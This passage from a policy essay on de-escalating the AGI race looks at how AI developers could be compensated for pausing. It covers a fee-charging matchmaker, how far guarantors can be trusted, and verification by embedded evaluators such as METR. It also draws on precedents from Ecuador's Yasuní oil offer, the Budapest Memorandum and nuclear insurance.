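Developers could pool some resources without merging. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a matchmaker that pairs companies to share computing power, data and research findings. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on research into keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

Suppose two companies would gain 10 between them by sharing, but finding a good match and negotiating a deal themselves would cost them 12, so they don't share. If the matchmaker can arrange the deal for a total fee of 6, each company gains 2 and both take part voluntarily. Because sharing also brings dangerous systems closer, the fee should equal the extra harm the deal is expected to cause.

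Kapelko uses Tan's model and finds that its "suicide region", where rivals rush into a bad bet, shrinks and eventually disappears as the research funded by the fees makes AI safer. But if more than a certain share of that research speeds up capabilities, the fund can never make up for this, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. In a stricter version of the model, any such speedup makes arranging a very large number of deals counterproductive.

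This condition is hard to meet because much safety research also makes models more useful. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability, but admits that some fields, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), have no agreed test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes narrower pooling, in which companies share computing power only for safety work and build joint models only to test safety methods. That would speed up capabilities less, but it would also produce smaller gains to tax.

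The matchmaker pays nothing to a company that restrains its AI development. A company that paused would have less to share and might drop out of the deals, so the scheme could slightly increase the disadvantage of restraining alone.

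## What makes a guarantee believable

A licence, a share of the profits or a cash payment protects a lone restrainer only if the party that promised it delivers once a rival races. The earlier calculations assumed that developers trusted the guarantor completely. If a developer thinks the guarantor will pay with probability q, a guarantee of g is worth only q × g to the developer. Full cover in the original table requires a guarantee worth more than 4, so if the developer thinks the guarantor has a 50% chance of paying, g must exceed 8.

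| Chance that the guarantor pays, q | Guarantee needed for full cover | Confidence in the rival needed if the guarantee is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 4 | 0% |
| 80% | above 5 | 0% |
| 50% | above 8 | 43% |
| 25% | above 16 | 58% |
| 10% | above 40 | 64% |

With no guarantee, the developer would need 67 percent confidence, so a promise it gives a one-in-ten chance of being kept is worth almost nothing. Raising the face value to make up for doubt is risky, because if sceptical developers later came to trust an offer of 16, it would exceed 11, the point where collusion becomes profitable.

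A guarantee that works never pays out, so developers can't estimate q from past payments. They have to judge it from the guarantor's finances, its legal obligations and its likely priorities when a claim arrives. That would be in the middle of a race, when a government might prefer to spend the money on its own AI projects.

### Who could pay

Deposit insurance relies on a government's power to tax. An AI guarantee may need a government too, depending on the size of the loss. In the refund bonus example, a six-month slowdown cost a company $4 billion. Anthropic raised about 20 times that when it listed its shares, so the largest developers could cover such a loss for one another.

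The loss would be far larger if the company also lost its market position because of the pause. OpenAI was worth about $800 billion in September 2026, judging by the value of the nonprofit's stake of roughly a quarter. If a pause reduced that by a tenth, the loss would be about $80 billion. Only a large state could promise that much, which is a little over 1 percent of annual US federal spending.

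The United States could therefore afford to be the guarantor, but one Congress may not honour what another promised. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 promised health insurers partial compensation if they lost money in the first three years of its new insurance marketplaces. Congress then stopped the health department from using its general funds for this, and the department paid about 13% of the first year's claims. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the rest, about $12 billion. By then most of the nonprofit insurers created under the same law had closed. A paused developer might not survive a six-year wait, so Congress would need to set the money aside when it makes the guarantee.

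A government that fears a Chinese lead in AI may be reluctant to pay its strongest company to hold back, and may press it to resume development instead.

Developers could insure one another. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that AI companies would own and pay into according to their risk. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, notes that American insurers are already exempt from much of antitrust law, provided the mutual doesn't arbitrarily exclude companies. The proposed mutual would cover harm that members' systems cause, not the sales a member loses by pausing. A court might refuse to treat payments for not competing as insurance.

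A mutual of five frontier developers would also be very small. If one paused and lost $4 billion, the other four would each owe $1 billion to a competitor they were overtaking. They would find it much harder to refuse if everyone had paid a deposit beforehand. Suppose each developer placed $4 billion with a court or an independent bank and forfeited it to the restrainers if it raced. Payment would then no longer depend on the payer's willingness, though tying up the money might cost each company $200 million a year in lost returns.

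States could lose deposits in the same way, and sometimes other governments already hold their money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid with income from the frozen assets. This shows that governments can make an aggressor pay without its consent, though it took them two years and they did not take the principal.

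### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

A group of states could share the cost of a guarantee, but each may leave the others to pay. In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return he asked foreign governments and private donors for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The United Nations Development Programme administered the fund for these contributions.

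By August 2013 donors had pledged $336 million, about 9 percent of the sum, but had delivered only $13.3 million. Correa cancelled the offer, saying that the world had failed Ecuador, and drilling began in 2016. In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted by 5.5 million to 3.9 million to stop the drilling, with no foreign payment on offer.

Leaving Ecuador's oil in the ground would have helped protect the climate for everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Donors also had reason to wonder whether a later president would drill anyway, so both sides had doubts. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan reached its funding target, but Ecuador was asking for 24 times as much.

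Ecuador wanted payment for restraint, so success would have cost donors the full $3.6 billion. Governments should find it easier to promise a guarantee that costs nothing when it works, but they might also be tempted to promise one without setting any money aside. A developer would therefore be wise to count only the money already in the fund. After six years, Ecuador's fund held less than half a percent of what the country had asked for.

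### Proving who restrained and who raced

A guarantor has to establish that the claimant held back and that a rival did not. The claimant will usually help prove its own restraint because it wants the money, but the rival has no such reason to allow an inspection.

Amodei calls outside evaluators with employee-like access "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can redact information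 in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

How fast a company is improving its AI is hard to measure, even from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

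If a guarantee paid a company for cutting its speed by a third, from 2 times the old rate to about 1.3, an evaluator could not reliably tell whether the company had slowed down, because METR's range of uncertainty includes both figures. METR's evaluation also took nearly twice as long as Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining.

It would be easier to check whether a company had started a training run above a certain size. An evaluator with access to the computing logs could find out in days. But the company could keep improving its methods while it held off, as Anthropic's staff could during its delay. A guarantor may therefore have to choose between paying for restraint it can verify and restraint that matters more.

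Experts can also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a pause or a payment had depended on that threshold, the contract would have needed a judge and a deadline for the decision.

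Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies. A guarantee could partly solve the first problem by ending a company's cover if the company sent the evaluators away. A law would do more, and in November Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators. The lack of independence is harder to fix, because few people both understand frontier AI well and have no connection to the companies that build it.

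OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The first assessments mostly concern whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works, so a guarantor could learn a lot from them about OpenAI's safety without learning whether the company was slowing down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements were signed, cautioned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

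A rival abroad may refuse to admit evaluators. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on tracking chips instead, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would look for hidden chips using power consumption data, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would check for banned research through interviews. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI or in how developers build it could make these checks less effective, for example if dangerous training came to need far fewer chips. The measures would also take time to prepare, and IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to start preparing them.

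The guarantor could instead presume that any developer refusing inspection is racing. A claimant would then get its money without having to prove that the rival was racing. But the guarantor would have to pay the same amount if the rival was holding back and had refused inspection to protect military secrets.

### False claims of restraint

A guarantee creates moral hazard because developers can earn money by seeming to restrain. One way is to pause in public and work in private. If the rival is racing, a developer that restrains honestly under a guarantee of 5 gets 5. A developer that races secretly gets 4 from racing and another 5 from the guarantor, a total of 9. If the guarantor detects the fraud with probability r, withholds the payment and imposes a fine of F, cheating doesn't pay as long as

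r > (c − d) / (g + F).

With no fine, the guarantor has to catch cheats more than 80 percent of the time to deter cheating. A fine of 5 lowers that to 40 percent, and a fine of 15 lowers it to 20 percent. Secret work is hard to prove, so a guarantor would want claimants to put down a large deposit that it could keep if it caught them cheating. A larger guarantee also makes cheating less attractive at the same fine, because a cheat who is caught loses more.

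A developer might also claim to be holding back when it is merely behind. If its new chips arrive two months late, it can call the delay a safety pause. Anthropic's delay seems to have been genuine, but to confirm that, an outsider would have to know that the company could have started in November. Evaluators already inside a company could check this, since they would have seen the training schedule before anyone announced a pause. The guarantor could also require developers to register their plans in advance and measure restraint against those plans.

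Then developers would have a reason to register more ambitious plans than they really had. Something similar happened with payments for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories, mostly in China and India, could earn carbon credits by destroying the gas. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it than necessary in order to be paid for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

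A third kind of claimant would really restrain, but only for the money. Suppose a weak developer expects 1 from staying in the race, compared with 4 for a strong one. A guarantee of 5 is far more than the weak developer needs, and other weak companies might start frontier programmes to be paid to stop them. The guarantor could limit cover to developers that had already trained a frontier model when the scheme began, and base each one's payment on its likely loss.

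Insurers often limit moral hazard by making customers bear part of the loss. Madiès's experiments suggest that partial cover would not remove the fear of restraining alone, so a guarantor would have to give full cover and rely on inspection instead.

### Guaranteeing security

For a state that fears military weakness, the nearest equivalent to compensation is a security guarantee, in which a strong state promises to defend a weaker one, often in the hope that it won't build nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea and found that such guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. They presented this as support for what policymakers already believed and other recent scholarship had questioned.

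Allies that went some way towards a nuclear bomb despite an American guarantee give some idea of what makes a guarantee credible. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) examines three of them, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea began its programme soon after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions there in 1971. It gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium, after the United States threatened their wider relationship. The guarantee therefore worked partly by reassuring South Korea and partly by giving the United States something to withhold. A guarantor of AI restraint might gain similar leverage, though a state that feared this would be slower to accept its protection.

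Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* describes another reason a threatened state may reject some kinds of protection, such as having an ally's nuclear weapons on its soil. A security commitment reduces the state's fear that its ally will abandon it in a war, but can increase the risk that the ally will drag it into one. In a survey experiment in Britain, credible American nuclear guarantees made people more worried about being pulled into an American conflict and more willing to invest in Britain's own weapons. A country that relied on American AI for its defence might have the same worry.

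A study summarised by LSE (2014) found that having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best ways to deter an attack, and that public alliance commitments were a more effective deterrent than stationing nuclear weapons abroad. This is encouraging for AI, since a clear public promise is much easier to make than moving data centres or model weights to another country. But nuclear alliances rest on decades of joint planning, and an attack on an ally is hard to miss. An AI guarantee would have to cover cyberattacks whose source is uncertain and a slow loss of relative strength, and in both cases it would be unclear when the ally should act.

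Ukraine's experience after 1994 shows how much the wording and the choice of guarantor matter. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

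American negotiators had deliberately offered "assurances", not guarantees. The memorandum required the signatories to consult if a question arose about the commitments, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. It did not require anyone to defend Ukraine. The United States and Britain later sent large amounts of weapons and money, well beyond what they had promised, but no troops. Russia had given the same assurances, broke them, and could veto action in the Security Council.

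It is hard to know how much Ukraine lost by giving up the warheads, since Moscow controlled the launch codes and keeping the weapons would have been expensive and diplomatically damaging. Ukraine did receive the reactor fuel it was promised in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. The fuel could be delivered as the warheads were handed over, whereas the promise of security had to hold for decades after Ukraine had nothing left to trade. An AI agreement could likewise release benefits in stages as a state gave up chips or opened data centres to inspectors.

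Security guarantees suit countries such as Japan or Britain, which have a stronger ally and could decide not to build frontier AI. The United States and China have no such ally. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Nobody could compensate the United States for that loss, so it would need either China's restraint or some confidence that it could resume in time.

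### Losses beyond any insurer

A guarantee protects even less against a catastrophe caused by a rival's system. A payment can't restore lives, and the guarantor may be among the victims. If a disaster would leave nobody able to pay, q can't be higher than the chance of avoiding that disaster. With a 30 percent chance of such a disaster, q is at most 70 percent however honest the guarantor is, and full cover rises from 4 to about 5.7.

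Governments stand behind some very large risks. In the United States, each nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout recounts that many insurers then stopped or severely limited their terrorism cover, and large building projects stalled because lenders required that cover. The government now pays 80 percent of insured losses above a certain level, up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme.

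Both schemes depend on the country surviving the event with its tax system and courts intact. Trout mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, 1,000 times the nuclear limit. A worse pandemic caused by a misused AI system could cost far more than these schemes could pay.

Private insurers are already withdrawing from much smaller AI risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover, and specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers can normally spread losses because customers' accidents happen separately, but one faulty model could harm thousands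 of customers at once. An insurer that won't cover the damage AI does to others is unlikely to insure a developer against the cost of pausing, which would be even harder to verify.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the nuclear scheme, partly to speed up the adoption of AI. That could help victims, including a lone restrainer harmed by somebody else's system, but it could also reduce the financial risk of racing. As Trout points out, a developer that would go bankrupt after a large disaster already avoids paying for part of the damage, and a public backstop could relieve it of more. If this raised the payoff for racing when the other side races from 4 to 4.5 and left the restrainer's payoff unchanged, a guarantee would have to exceed 4.5 instead of 4. Charging developers for the backstop in proportion to the risks they take would offset this, provided the insurer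 could tell which ones were taking them.
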